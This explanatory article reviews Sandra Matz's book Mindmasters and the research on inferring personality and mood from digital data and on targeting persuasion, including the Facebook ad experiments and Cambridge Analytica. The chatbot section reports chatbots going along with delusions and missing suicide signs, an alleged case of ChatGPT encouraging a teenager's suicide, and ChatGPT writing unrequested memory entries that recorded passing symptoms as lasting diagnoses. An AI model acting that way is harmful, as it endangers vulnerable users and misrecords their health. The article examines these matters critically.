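# Sandra Matz's "Mindmasters": how data is used to predict and change behavior

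## The book, its village comparison and its reception

*Mindmasters: The Data-Driven Science of Predicting and Changing Human Behavior* is a popular science book by Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School. Harvard Business Review Press published it in January 2025. It covers what companies, governments and political campaigns can learn about people's characters from the data they leave behind when they use technology, and how those organizations can use that knowledge. Matz argues that the same methods can exploit people or help them, and that individuals cannot control which happens by managing their data one app at a time.

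Matz earned her first degree at Freiburg in Germany and finished a doctorate in Cambridge's psychology department in July 2017, according to The Psychometrics Centre, the Cambridge research group in which she worked. She joined Columbia the same year. According to Columbia Business School's profile *Sandra Matz*, she holds a named chair and has published more than fifty academic papers, several of them on advertising, spending and personality. She has also worked with companies, including the hotel chain Hilton. She ran some of the studies she describes, and former Cambridge colleagues ran others. She therefore knows the methods at first hand and has a professional interest in their success.

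### The terms

In an interview with Cox (2025), *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, Matz defined digital footprints as the traces people leave as they interact with technology. Some are "identity claims", such as a post or a public playlist, which people leave on purpose to show others who they are. Others are "behavioral residue", which people leave without meaning to, such as a card payment or the location record that a phone keeps all day. Both terms come from offline research. The psychologist Sam Gosling asked strangers to judge people's personalities from their bedrooms and offices, where a poster is a claim and an unmade bed is residue. Matz says his work inspired all of her research on digital data.

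The book's central term is "psychological targeting". *Protect Yourself* (2025), a TD Magazine review for workplace trainers, quotes Matz's definition of it as the process of "influencing people's thoughts, feelings, and behaviors based on predicted psychological ...". Taken literally, this covers only the attempt to influence, but Matz uses the term more broadly in interviews. In *Sandra Matz* (2025), a podcast from the Chicago comedy company The Second City, she said that targeting has two stages, "insight and then influence", so the term also includes inferring a person's character from data.

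Matz's definition of psychological targeting also specifies that the traits are predicted. Read strictly, it excludes one of her favorite examples of a good use, a trial that encouraged people on low incomes to save. As she explained on the leadership podcast Coaching for Leaders, users in the trial filled in personality questionnaires, so nobody had to predict their traits from their digital footprints. The trial tested whether a message works better when it is written to suit a known trait, not whether it would still work if software had guessed the trait.

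Most of the traits in question belong to the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. The model gives each person a position on five scales and does not sort people into types:

- Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas and experiences.
- Conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline.
- Extraversion is sociability and energy in company.
- Agreeableness is warmth and concern for other people. Low scorers tend to be competitive and critical.
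- Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to feel low.

These scales link prediction to influence. Matz contrasted psychological targeting with older methods in Rotman Visiting Experts' *The psychology of data*, a podcast from the University of Toronto's business school. Amazon's recommendations predict a customer's likely purchases from past ones by comparing that customer with the rest, and need no theory of what the customer is like. Psychological targeting first turns many kinds of record into a description of character, such as "extroverted", and somebody then writes a message for an extrovert. The advantage is that a trait can be used in other settings. A shop's sales records are of little help to a bank that wants its customers to save, but a trait score might help if it is accurate and the trait has some bearing on saving.

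### How the book proceeds

Bob Morris, in his review *Mindmasters*, reproduces Matz's own outline of the book. The introduction, "The Digital Village", describes her childhood. Part 1, on prediction, opens with a short guide to machine learning and an account of the Big Five. It then covers the evidence from Facebook likes and status updates, photographs of faces, Google searches, and smartphones. It ends with how context, including the places people visit, affects their thinking and behavior.

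In Part 2, Matz explains why people should care. She starts with examples of targeting, including a campaign for beauty products and the work of Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. She then discusses how the same techniques might improve people's savings, their mental health and perhaps their politics, followed by the harms, which she thinks go well beyond lost privacy. She concludes that readers should be both "scared" and "elated".

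Part 3 is about changing the rules. Matz explains why being in charge of one's own data can be a burden, how law and technology could make exploitation harder, and what people who want to pool their data might learn from wine growers' co-operatives. A three-page epilogue, "The Moral Imperative to Shape Our Future", ends the main text on page 195. Part 1, on prediction, runs to about page 90, nearly half of the main text.

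The parts depend on one another, but only to an extent. If the predictions in Part 1 were poor, most of the benefits in Part 2 would be lost, since an app cannot give good personal advice based on wrong predictions about its user. But some of the harms would remain. A lender that rejects people because of a personality score harms them whether or not the score is right, and arguably more when it is wrong.

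### The village

Matz grew up in a village of about 500 people in the southwest corner of Germany, with two restaurants, one church and no shops. She told stories about it to Shankar Vedantam, the host of Hidden Brain's *What Your Online Self Reveals About You*. When she was eight or nine, her pet rabbit got into a neighbor's vegetable garden, and the whole street soon joined the search, with one person managing the traffic. At fifteen she persuaded her boyfriend to let her try his motorcycle on an abandoned airfield, and crashed it. The repair cost her a year's earnings from tutoring, but she minded the publicity more. Everybody knew about the crash as soon as the bike reached the shop, and people questioned her about it for weeks. Some told her they had thought she was one of the good kids, while others thought it was brave and recalled what they had got up to at her age.

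The same neighbors could be a great help. Toward the end of school, Matz wanted to take a year off to travel, but few of her friends were considering it and she worried about wasting time. Neighbors told her she had always seemed to be longing to see the world, urged her to go and helped her find a job to pay for it. She thinks they saw her more clearly in some ways than she saw herself.

On Coaching for Leaders, Matz described the other side of village life, a sense of someone "pulling the strings behind my back". The host, Dave Stachowiak, read out the book's passage about how she coped. She worked out what game the village was playing and what she wanted from it, and learned to play it to her advantage: "Suddenly, I was winning more than I was losing."

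Matz bases her comparison on her memories of life in a German village. *The Nosy Neighbor is Your Web Browser*, her own summary of the book, compares her sixty-year-old neighbor Klaus with a digital neighbor that reads her Facebook messages, notes the news she shares, collects her card purchases, follows her phone and films her face through public cameras. Her neighbors in the village observed her music, her boyfriends and her weekends, inferred what she hoped for and feared, and used this to steer her. Matz argues that companies with the right software now do the same to everyone, in New York as much as in a village. Her neighbors' close knowledge of her brought both support and manipulation, so she expects close knowledge online to bring both as well.

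The village comparison explains the mechanism well and makes the technology somewhat less mysterious. Matz often points out that much of the inference is counting words and noticing fairly obvious links, such as extroverts writing about their weekends, which a neighbor could do too. Her conclusion about good and bad is less convincing, because it assumes that whatever made the neighbors' knowledge useful to her has some equivalent online.

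After the motorcycle crash, Matz knew who had heard about it because they came up and asked her. She could give her side, and several of them told her embarrassing stories of their own. Villagers learned about each other, and a neighbor who had the wrong idea about her could find that out by talking to her. Someone whose phone sends its location to an advertising company learns nothing about the company in return, and usually has no idea what it has concluded about them.

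No single party online is in Klaus's position either. Facebook holds the messages, a bank or card company holds the purchases, and whoever runs the cameras holds the footage. A full portrait exists only where somebody has combined these records. Meta, which owns Facebook, may come closest. Matz notes that it receives what people choose to post and often, through its phone apps, their location, call logs and photographs. But "digital neighbor" is a loose name for a mixture of software, devices and firms, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible. The intentions behind an algorithm are those of the firm that chose its goal, so anyone drafting a law or making a complaint has to identify that firm.

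Matz could also leave most of the village's opinion of her behind when she moved away for university and then to New York, whereas digital records follow people and last. She makes this point forcefully herself with the line "Data is permanent, but leadership isn't." Her example is that after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, women had to worry that old searches and location histories could become evidence against them.

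The villagers and companies differ most in motive. The neighbors who recommended a gap year lived in the same small place as Matz's family and would have heard about it if the advice had turned out badly. They also helped make it possible. A company's interest in a customer is narrower. In Matz's example, a life insurer looks for anxious people, sends them repeated offers and plays on their worry to sell them the most expensive policy. Matz says the policy might suit them, but the insurer profits whether or not it does.

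The village also had disadvantages compared with the internet. Matz's neighbors knew her personally, lived nearby and cared how her life went, but she still felt exposed and manipulated in ways she could not control. People with a stake in someone's life tend to have opinions about how she should live. A cosmetics company does not care who rides a motorcycle, and many people who have left small places would prefer that indifference to their neighbors' attention. Still, the neighbors' closeness and concern explain why they gave good advice so readily, and there is no reason to expect such advice from a data company merely because it knows as much as Klaus did.

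Matz told Stachowiak that the village comparison can seem "paradoxical", since village life rested on personal ties and algorithms have now taken the neighbors' place. She immediately added that technology has the same two sides, but did not ask how losing those ties affects the good one. Vedantam, rather than Matz, remarked on Hidden Brain that the watchers in the new village are anonymous and do not all have people's best interests at heart. Matz is more forthcoming about mistakes. She says that predictions that are accurate on average still go wrong for individuals, and she advises companies to show customers what the software has inferred and let them correct it, which would restore a little of the village's two-way exchange.

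She concedes the most on the lesson she drew as a teenager. On the Toronto podcast she agreed that people who understand how the system works can protect themselves better, but said the technology moves so fast that she has trouble keeping up even though it is her job. She told Cox that when her baby is crying and she needs something online, she just clicks "accept all". Her summary of the book calls navigating the digital village alone "a nearly impossible task". When Stachowiak asked what she had changed her mind about while working on the book, she said she had become much more pessimistic about what consumers can do for themselves. Her teenage success in the village is therefore a poor model for internet users, and Matz does not really offer it as one.

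In Part 3, Matz proposes collective solutions: regulation, technology that leaves data on people's own devices, and data co-operatives, which members own and use to manage their data together. According to one early reader on Goodreads, Matz calls this "returning to the village". The phrase explains the village comparison better than the story of Klaus does. Members of a co-operative can see who holds their data and vote on what happens to it, and there are no outside owners to profit from it. The neighbors' knowledge had these advantages too, but the trade in personal data lacks them.

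### Reception

A search found few independent reviews, most of them short and friendly. The earliest, Publishers Weekly's *Mindmasters* (2024), appeared in the American book trade's main magazine on October 25, more than two months before the book came out. The reviewer called the book an "eye-opening debut exposé" and found it unsettling. Most of the one-paragraph review retells Matz's examples, including a robot vacuum cleaner that photographed a woman in her bathroom and the possibility that banks will refuse loans to very agreeable people because studies have found they default more often.

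TD Magazine reviewed the book on February 1, 2025, and recommended it as an "excellent, easy-to-digest guide" to data privacy. The reviewer went further than Matz in at least one place, writing that data can diagnose and treat mental illness at an early stage. Matz has repeatedly said that tracking people's movements by phone is not a diagnostic tool and can at best give an early warning, and Columbia Business School quotes her saying so in its report on one of her talks.

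Jonathan Wai also reviewed the book for the journal *Science*, in *Data crumbs and sitting ducks*. The review's summary line describes footprints that offer "potentially lucrative personality insights to the highest bidders". Booksellers, including The Nile, reprint a sentence from *Science* that praises Matz's clear writing and her "compelling and current case" for taking the threats of targeting seriously. That sentence emphasizes the threats, whereas Matz also wants readers to be hopeful. The Nile's *Mindmasters* page also quotes a line from the *Financial Times* that describes the book without judging it.

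Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so the extracts are weak evidence of a review's overall conclusion. The advance praise printed beside them consists of endorsements rather than reviews, from Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, Katy Milkman, Angela Duckworth and Dan Ariely, who all write popular books on human behavior. Stephens-Davidowitz, whom Matz described on Hidden Brain as a close friend, called *Mindmasters* "undeniably important".

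Bloggers have been even more positive. Morris thinks the book is brilliant and that any one of its parts is worth several times the price. Kevin Coldiron's piece, *Mindmasters*, is nearly as enthusiastic, but it accompanies and advertises his podcast interview with Matz. Neither the bloggers nor the two trade magazines check her claims against the sample sizes or effect sizes in the studies behind them.

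Ordinary readers have been somewhat less enthusiastic. Of 382 ratings on Goodreads, 71 percent gave the book four or five stars and about 5 percent gave it one or two. Some of the most excited comments date from the week of publication and come from accounts with only one or two reviews, which is a reason to discount them. Readers agree that the book is easy to read, and one finished it in about a day, but several wanted more depth. Ibrahim Abouzied, writing on January 29, 2025, liked the chapters on prediction best and thought Matz's perspective nuanced. He complained, however, that the science felt "watered down", which frustrated him all the more because Matz is a notable scientist in the field. Readers who share his question about how strong the evidence is have to consult the papers.

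## How algorithms infer personality and mood from data

People's data includes identity claims, which they make on purpose, such as a public playlist, and behavioral residue, which they leave without meaning to, such as signs that their phone keeps running out of battery. Matz gave the battery example on The Jordan Harbinger Show, an interview podcast. She said that people who let their phones die tend to be less organized and that she expects this to be just as true in twenty years, but she gave no figure for the link. In another of her examples, a gun owner never mentions guns online, but location records show repeated trips to a shooting range, so anyone holding those records can easily infer an interest in guns. She finds such residue more intrusive than posts.

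Many traces are partly deliberate and partly not. Someone who posts about a vacation chooses the subject and the photographs, but hardly chooses how often to write "I". The meaning of a trace can also change over time. Matz mentions *Game of Thrones*, which at first appealed mainly to nerdy, open-minded fantasy fans and later to nearly everyone. A model trained on data from the early fans would make wrong predictions about the later ones.

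### Training and testing a model

To build a model that predicts personality, researchers need both digital footprints and answers to a personality questionnaire from the same people. Much of the best-known work got both from MyPersonality, a Facebook app described in Peters and Matz's *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023). Its users took a real personality test, saw their results, and could donate their profiles, Likes and status updates to research.

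Matz describes the next step, fitting the model, as trial and error. The program predicts that a fan of Lady Gaga is extroverted, compares the prediction with that person's questionnaire score, and adjusts how much weight it gives to liking Lady Gaga. In the simplest models, every Like has a small positive or negative weight for each trait, and the prediction for a new person is the sum of the weights of that person's Likes. Matz compares the process to the training of chick sexers, hatchery workers who learn to tell male chicks from female ones. They pick up a chick, guess its sex, and hear from a supervisor whether they were right. After enough chicks, they become good at it but can't explain how they do it.

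Finally, researchers test the model on people it has not seen. A flexible model can learn coincidences in its sample, such as three introverts who happened to like the same bakery, and will then look far more accurate than it is when tested on the same people. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (2021), Müller, Chen, Matz and colleagues trained their models on 80 percent of the participants and tested them on the other 20 percent, and repeated this with 100 different splits. In their smaller sample, giving the model more information about each person made its predictions worse, probably because it learned such coincidences. But the people held back for testing come from the same sample, so a good result does not guarantee that the model will work on anyone else.

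### Three hundred Likes

Matz's most quoted claim is that an algorithm with 300 Facebook Likes can judge someone's personality better than a spouse can. The claim comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Facebook friends' judgments correlated at 0.49.

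The University of Cambridge reported that the model needed ten Likes to judge someone's personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 a parent or sibling, and 300 a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes at the time, so a typical person's spouse was still more accurate than the model. Matz acknowledges this and makes the reasonable guess that, with today's data and models, the computer is "probably" ahead.

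"Accurate" here means close to what people said about themselves. The researchers compared the human judges' answers about each volunteer with the volunteer's own, so a wife who rates her husband as messier than he rates himself is scored as less accurate, even if she is right. The model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of self-descriptions of this kind. Friends on MyPersonality answered only ten questions, which makes their ratings less precise.

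Youyou and colleagues also looked beyond self-description. The model's judgments predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgments did, and they predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own ratings. This is good evidence that the model's judgments reflected something real. But part of the advantage may have a simpler explanation, since a Like for a politician's page is evidence of someone's politics regardless of what it implies about their character.

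Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that two measures have in common. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computer methods in psychology, does this for a correlation of 0.40, which comes to 16 percent. The model's 0.56 comes to 31 percent, and the friends' 0.49 to 24 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, a person whom the model puts in the more extroverted half of the population belongs there about 69 times in 100. Friends would be right about 66 times, and guessing at random would be right 50 times. An advertiser with a million customers can make money from this level of accuracy, but it is a poor basis for a decision about one person. The gap between the computer and the friends is also much smaller than the headline suggests.

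### Pronouns and faces

Matz's favorite example of a hidden signal is the use of "I", "me" and "myself". On Guy Kawasaki's podcast Remarkable People, she recalled the psychologist James Pennebaker asking a room of colleagues what frequent use of these words might mean. Everyone at her table said narcissism. The answer was emotional distress, because people who feel bad keep asking themselves why and whether it will ever stop, which shows in their language. She told Harbinger that distressed people use such words about 40 percent more.

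A difference in averages of that size still leaves a lot of overlap between distressed people and everyone else. One reason is that people with little money also refer to themselves more, because, Matz says, it is hard to worry about the world's problems while trying to pay the rent. Someone who counted only pronouns could therefore mistake a poor person for a depressed one. It is also unclear whether distress causes every verbal sign that goes with it. Distressed people write more about aches and illness, for example, but the illness may have come first. This matters little for prediction, Matz says, but it matters to anyone who wants to help.

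Matz's evidence on faces is more disputed. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that software trained on photographs from a dating site, when shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, could tell which was which 81 percent of the time. The software would make many more mistakes finding gay men in a crowd, where they are a small minority. When Matz tried the task herself, she did barely better than chance.

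Critics, including the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov, replied that the software might have picked up glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angles. One of Matz's own examples supports their point. She said on Coaching for Leaders that extroverted women have blonder hair and bluer eyes in their pictures, probably because they more often dye their hair and wear colored lenses. She added that they tend to photograph themselves from above. These choices about how to look in a picture are identity claims.

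Matz thinks the bone structure of a face might also be linked to personality. Testosterone affects both the face and aggression, and a beautiful baby who gets smiles from everyone may grow up more outgoing. These are her reasons why a link could exist, but they don't show that it does or how strong it is. She told Harbinger that the research is "quite controversial" and qualified her discussion of its consequences with "if this is true". Those consequences would be serious, because people still show their faces in public when they leave their phones at home.

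### What language models can infer

These studies are now fairly old, and the work on Likes and faces required a model trained for the purpose on thousands of people. With a large language model such as ChatGPT, anyone can paste in a few posts and ask for a personality profile. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 MyPersonality users and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on every trait. The results correlated with the users' own scores at 0.29 on average, and at 0.31 for GPT-4 alone. Earlier researchers had reached about 0.37 with a model trained specifically on Facebook text. Matz told Harbinger that language models are "almost as accurate" as models trained for the task, which is a little generous, since correlations of 0.29 and 0.37 account for about 8 and 14 percent of the variation in users' scores.

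Researchers have had less success with interviews. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models score the personality traits of 555 American adults from transcripts of them talking about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and in the main comparison no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), researchers also trained models on interviews, but every correlation stayed below 0.26.

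When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same transcripts, it produced nearly the same scores each time. A user could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues got much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Participants recorded whatever was passing through their minds or kept daily video diaries. The models' scores matched participants' self-reports about as well as, or better than, friends' and relatives' ratings usually do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the scores also predicted people's stress, social behavior and mental health diagnoses.

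The material probably explains some of the difference. An interview about a stressful event may reveal more about the event than about the speaker, whereas a diary lets people talk about whatever is on their minds. The ten-item questionnaire that Zhu and colleagues used also limits agreement, because it has only two questions per trait and no model can closely match imprecise scores. Their models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which was lightweight even in 2025, so the models of late 2026 could exceed 0.25.

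Language models also misjudge some groups more than others. Peters and Matz found larger errors for men than for women on several traits. The models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, so the errors came mainly from placing a whole group too high or too low. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, a 2026 study, gives starker examples. In it, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed messages in which users stated their age, sex or country and asked a model to infer these from the rest. The model did very well on country overall, but it mistook half of the women for men and half of the Pakistanis for people from elsewhere, often America or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

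Most of these predictions needed little text. The first 5 percent of a chat history contained most of the clues to gender and country, and Peters and Matz got much of their accuracy from 20 status updates. Posting rarely therefore protects people less than they might assume. Collecting more of the same kind of data also may not make a mediocre prediction good.

### Depression and false alarms

Matz's most ambitious proposal is to use phones to detect early signs of depression. A phone could detect that its owner is leaving the house less than usual, moving less and making fewer calls, and then suggest looking into it. Someone with a history of depression might set it to alert a spouse as well. Early alerts could help because people who are already deep in a depression find it hard to ask for help. Matz would prefer that a dedicated organization run the service rather than Facebook, with software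 that analyzes the data on the phone itself.

Her own study with Müller and colleagues is the main reason for doubt. They used location data and symptom surveys from an app called MindDoc. Among 57 students at one university, a model that predicted depression from location did well, with an AUC of 0.82. This means it gave a student with at least mild depression a higher risk score than a student without it 82 percent of the time. Among 5,262 MindDoc users across the United States, the same procedure had an AUC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from simple facts such as age and education were slightly better, at 0.59. Training separate models for more similar people, such as those of the same age and sex, did not help either, with an average AUC of 0.52.

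The researchers' explanation is that location has no meaning by itself. A person who stays home all day may be depressed, or may have a baby, the flu or a remote job. Students on one campus have similar timetables, so an absence stands out. Predictions based on language may generalize better than those based on location. Müller and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.69 for Facebook posts, though that figure comes from 686 patients at a single urban clinic. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a 2024 review of research on undergraduates, lists the favorable student result of 82 percent and rates the evidence from all the studies it covers as very low in quality.

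Matz can defend her proposed early warning against the results of her own paper, because Müller and colleagues compared different people with each other, while the warning would compare people with their own past. A man who always works from home would not set it off. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes some evidence for her version, a study in which patients' symptoms worsened as they spent more time at home. But those patients were stable, used the app irregularly, and had gaps in their location data. Another study in the review had 16 participants. Her idea remains plausible but largely untested on the public.

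Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most people are not depressed at any given time. If 80 of 1,000 users are depressed, a detector that catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest would catch 56 people and miss 24. It would also flag 184 of the 920 who are not depressed, so only 56 of its 240 alarms, about 23 percent, would be correct. This detector is about as good as the one that worked on the students. The table compares it with a detector as weak as the one Müller and colleagues tested nationally, set to raise the same number of false alarms. It also shows the good detector used only by people at high risk. All the figures are illustrative.

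| Detector and users | Depressed, per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector, general users | 80 | 56 | 24 | 184 | 23% |
| Weak detector, general users | 80 | 22 | 58 | 184 | 11% |
| Good detector, high-risk users | 300 | 210 | 90 | 140 | 60% |

Matz accepts that there will be false alarms but thinks they do little harm. "Even if it turns out to be a false alarm in the end," she told an audience at Columbia Business School, "we give you a chance to look into it". This is fair for a person who has chosen the tool and knows how often it is wrong. The last row of the table also supports her view. People who have been depressed before are the most likely to choose such a tool, and among them a much larger share of the alarms would be right.

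Her reply works less well for a service aimed at everyone. Müller and colleagues warned that false positives lead people who are not ill to seek help and "bind scarce resources". If most of the 184 went to see a therapist, they would lengthen the wait for therapy, which the technology is meant to reduce. An alert sent to a spouse is also harder to ignore than a message on one's own screen, especially if the alerts keep coming. Matz's argument also covers only false alarms. Even if they chose the tool freely, the 24 people it missed might take the lack of an alert as a sign that they are fine and put off seeing a doctor. Her paper with Müller also raises the danger of such delays.

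### Chatbots where there are no therapists

A warning about someone's mental health is of little use if nobody is available to respond. According to the World Health Organization, there are 13 mental health workers of all kinds for every 100,000 inhabitants. That is a severe shortage, though less extreme than Matz made it sound on Coaching for Leaders, where she cited the figure as 13 therapists for every 100,000 people looking for treatment. She thinks chatbots could fill part of the gap, saying that they may not be perfect but are "certainly better than not having any care at all".

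One trial supports Matz's claim for one kind of chatbot. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported on Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell considerably more among the users. The comparison suits Matz's claim because a waiting list is close to her "no care at all". But the trial was short, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in.

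Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general product with no clinician watching. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested language models and commercial therapy bots and found that they sometimes went along with delusions and missed signs that a user was thinking of suicide. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the lawsuit alone doesn't prove the allegation. Nobody knows how many other users chatbots have talked out of harming themselves. But for someone in a crisis, a bad answer can be worse than none, and a chatbot that feels helpful may delay a call to someone who could help.

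Chatbots also draw conclusions about the people who confide in them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health information in 21 percent of them. They also found that ChatGPT had created more than 95 percent of the entries in its memory, the notes it keeps about a user for later conversations, without being asked. Some entries recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis, so a person who mentions a few bad nights could be permanently recorded as having a disorder. Matz's early warning depends on detecting changes in people, but a lasting diagnosis in memory would not reflect their recovery.

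## Using a psychological profile to change behavior

On Guy Kawasaki's podcast Remarkable People, Matz said that "the more you understand about someone, the more power you have over their behavior". That statement combines several claims that need separate evidence. Software may correctly identify a woman as an introvert, but an ad written for introverts may still work no better on her than any other ad. If it does work better, the gain may be too small to matter to anyone except the advertiser.

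### The Facebook advertising experiments

The best-known evidence that matched messages work comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports on three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers select people by Likes but not by personality. The researchers therefore used the MyPersonality data to work out the average extroversion of each Like's fans, and picked a list of Likes from each end of the scale, such as "Making People Laugh" for extroverts and "Stargate" for introverts. Anyone with at least one Like from a list could see the ads.

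This is a crude way to guess a trait. Fans of the introverted Likes scored only 0.20 standard deviations below average on extroversion. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of them were below average. The extroverted Likes were more accurate, with about 71 percent of fans above average. Matz and her co-authors therefore argue that their results are conservative, since a model with someone's full history would sort people more accurately.

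The largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer and ran for seven days. Designers made five ads for extroverts, one with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and five for introverts, one with "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women aged 18 to 40 from each audience saw one kind or the other. Those who saw ads matched to their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw mismatched ads, but no more likely to click.

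The campaign reached 3.1 million women, and 390 of them bought something. Matched ads produced 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ads 9.8, so matching added about one sale for every 19,000 women reached. That can still be worthwhile when ads are cheap. The retailer spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched ads and nearly £13 with mismatched ones.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. Ads matched to the audience's level of openness got 1.38 times as many clicks and 1.31 times as many installs as mismatched ads. That was about one extra install for every 650 people reached. The table gives the purchases and installs for each audience.

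| Audience and product | Matched ad, per 100,000 reached | Mismatched ad, per 100,000 reached |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty products | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extroverts, beauty products | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness, crossword app | 956 | 415 |
| High openness, crossword app | 478 | 537 |

The last campaign promoted a bubble-shooting game to women who already played similar games and who, judging by their Likes, were fairly introverted. The company's usual ad began "Ready? FIRE!" and the new one asked "Phew! Hard day?" The new ad raised installs from 0.32 to 0.37 percent of those reached. This comparison is closer to an advertiser's real choice, because the company was already using the other ad. But there was no extroverted audience, so the new ad may have been better regardless of personality. The researchers say further analyses suggest that this was not the whole explanation.

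### The dispute over the results

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online experiments, objected in a 2018 letter to the journal that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software chose which members of an audience saw each ad, and companies design such software to find the people most likely to respond. Even within one audience, women who saw the extrovert ads may have differed in age or interest in make-up from those who saw the introvert ads. In the crossword campaign, one ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926. Random assignment with equal odds would be very unlikely to produce such a gap, although unequal numbers do not by themselves bias a rate.

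In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it unlikely to explain their results. The sales pattern supports their view, because software that found better customers for the introvert ads would have raised those ads' sales in both audiences, whereas each audience bought more from the ads matched to it. Still, Facebook may have optimized each pairing of ad and audience separately. Oddly, matched ads attracted no more clicks than mismatched ones but led to more purchases per hundred clicks, 4.6 against 3.0. The wording may have attracted better-suited customers, or Facebook may have found them.

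Advertisers still face this problem. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz explain in *The A-B Test Deception* that even the platforms' own tools for randomized tests let the software deliver each ad to a different mix of users.

Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman, marketing researchers in Australia, challenged the paper in a second letter, and Matz and her co-authors replied that the effects were robust. A robust effect, one that survives different statistical tests, can still add little to ordinary advertising. Mismatched ads are easy to beat because nobody would choose to run them. Without targeting, an advertiser can still find out which ad is better and show it to everyone.

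Based on the figures in the table, showing all the women the introvert ads would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 when ads were matched to personality. The gain of about 11 percent comes entirely from the extroverts, and the difference between the two kinds of ad in that group could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the ad written for conventional people did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so matching gained nothing over using that ad alone. The experiments are reasonable evidence that some people respond differently to different ads, but much weaker evidence that an advertiser with one good ad needs to know anyone's personality.

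Poor predictions may explain part of this. Matz said on unSILOed Podcast's *How Big Data Has Transformed Personalization* that mistakes about individuals hurt companies too, because they end up "optimizing for something that's not actually true". Better predictions could make matching more profitable, but only for products where the trait affects what people want to hear.

### Cambridge Analytica

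Cambridge Analytica tried to use voters' personalities to influence elections. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app that gave people a personality test and collected data about them and their Facebook friends. He used the data to score the personalities of millions of American voters and supplied the scores to the company. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, then promoted the company's supposed success at changing votes by exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities, as Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky recount in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

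People often connect Matz with the company because she did her doctorate at Cambridge on the same subject. She told Kawasaki that she had nothing to do with it "other than trying to take them down". When journalists in Switzerland were investigating the company, she and her colleagues helped them understand how someone could obtain the data and turn it into profiles. She calls this "a point of pride" and says it made her think a lot about ethics. She was careful at the time about what the company had achieved. The 2017 paper mentions reports that a presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but calls their truth "uncertain".

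Official inquiries established much about how Cambridge Analytica handled data but very little about whether its targeting influenced voters. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company had deceived Facebook users to collect their information. A British parliamentary committee warned that relentless targeting of voters' fears was contributing to a "democratic crisis". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, finished her investigation in 2020 and found that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software, and that some of its own staff doubted what it told clients. Simchon and colleagues list the Vote Leave campaign among its clients, but the Commissioner found that the company had no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries about UKIP data.

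None of these inquiries measured whether the messages changed anyone's vote, and the company never published a controlled test. Its executives admitted to *The New York Times* in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. Kogan later said that his scores were far too inaccurate to target individuals, though by then he had good reason to play down their value. The company wronged the people whose data it took, whether or not its methods worked. The scandal is evidence that the company tried to influence voters through psychological targeting, but people who cite it as proof that such targeting can swing an election are relying on the company's sales claims.

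### Helping people save

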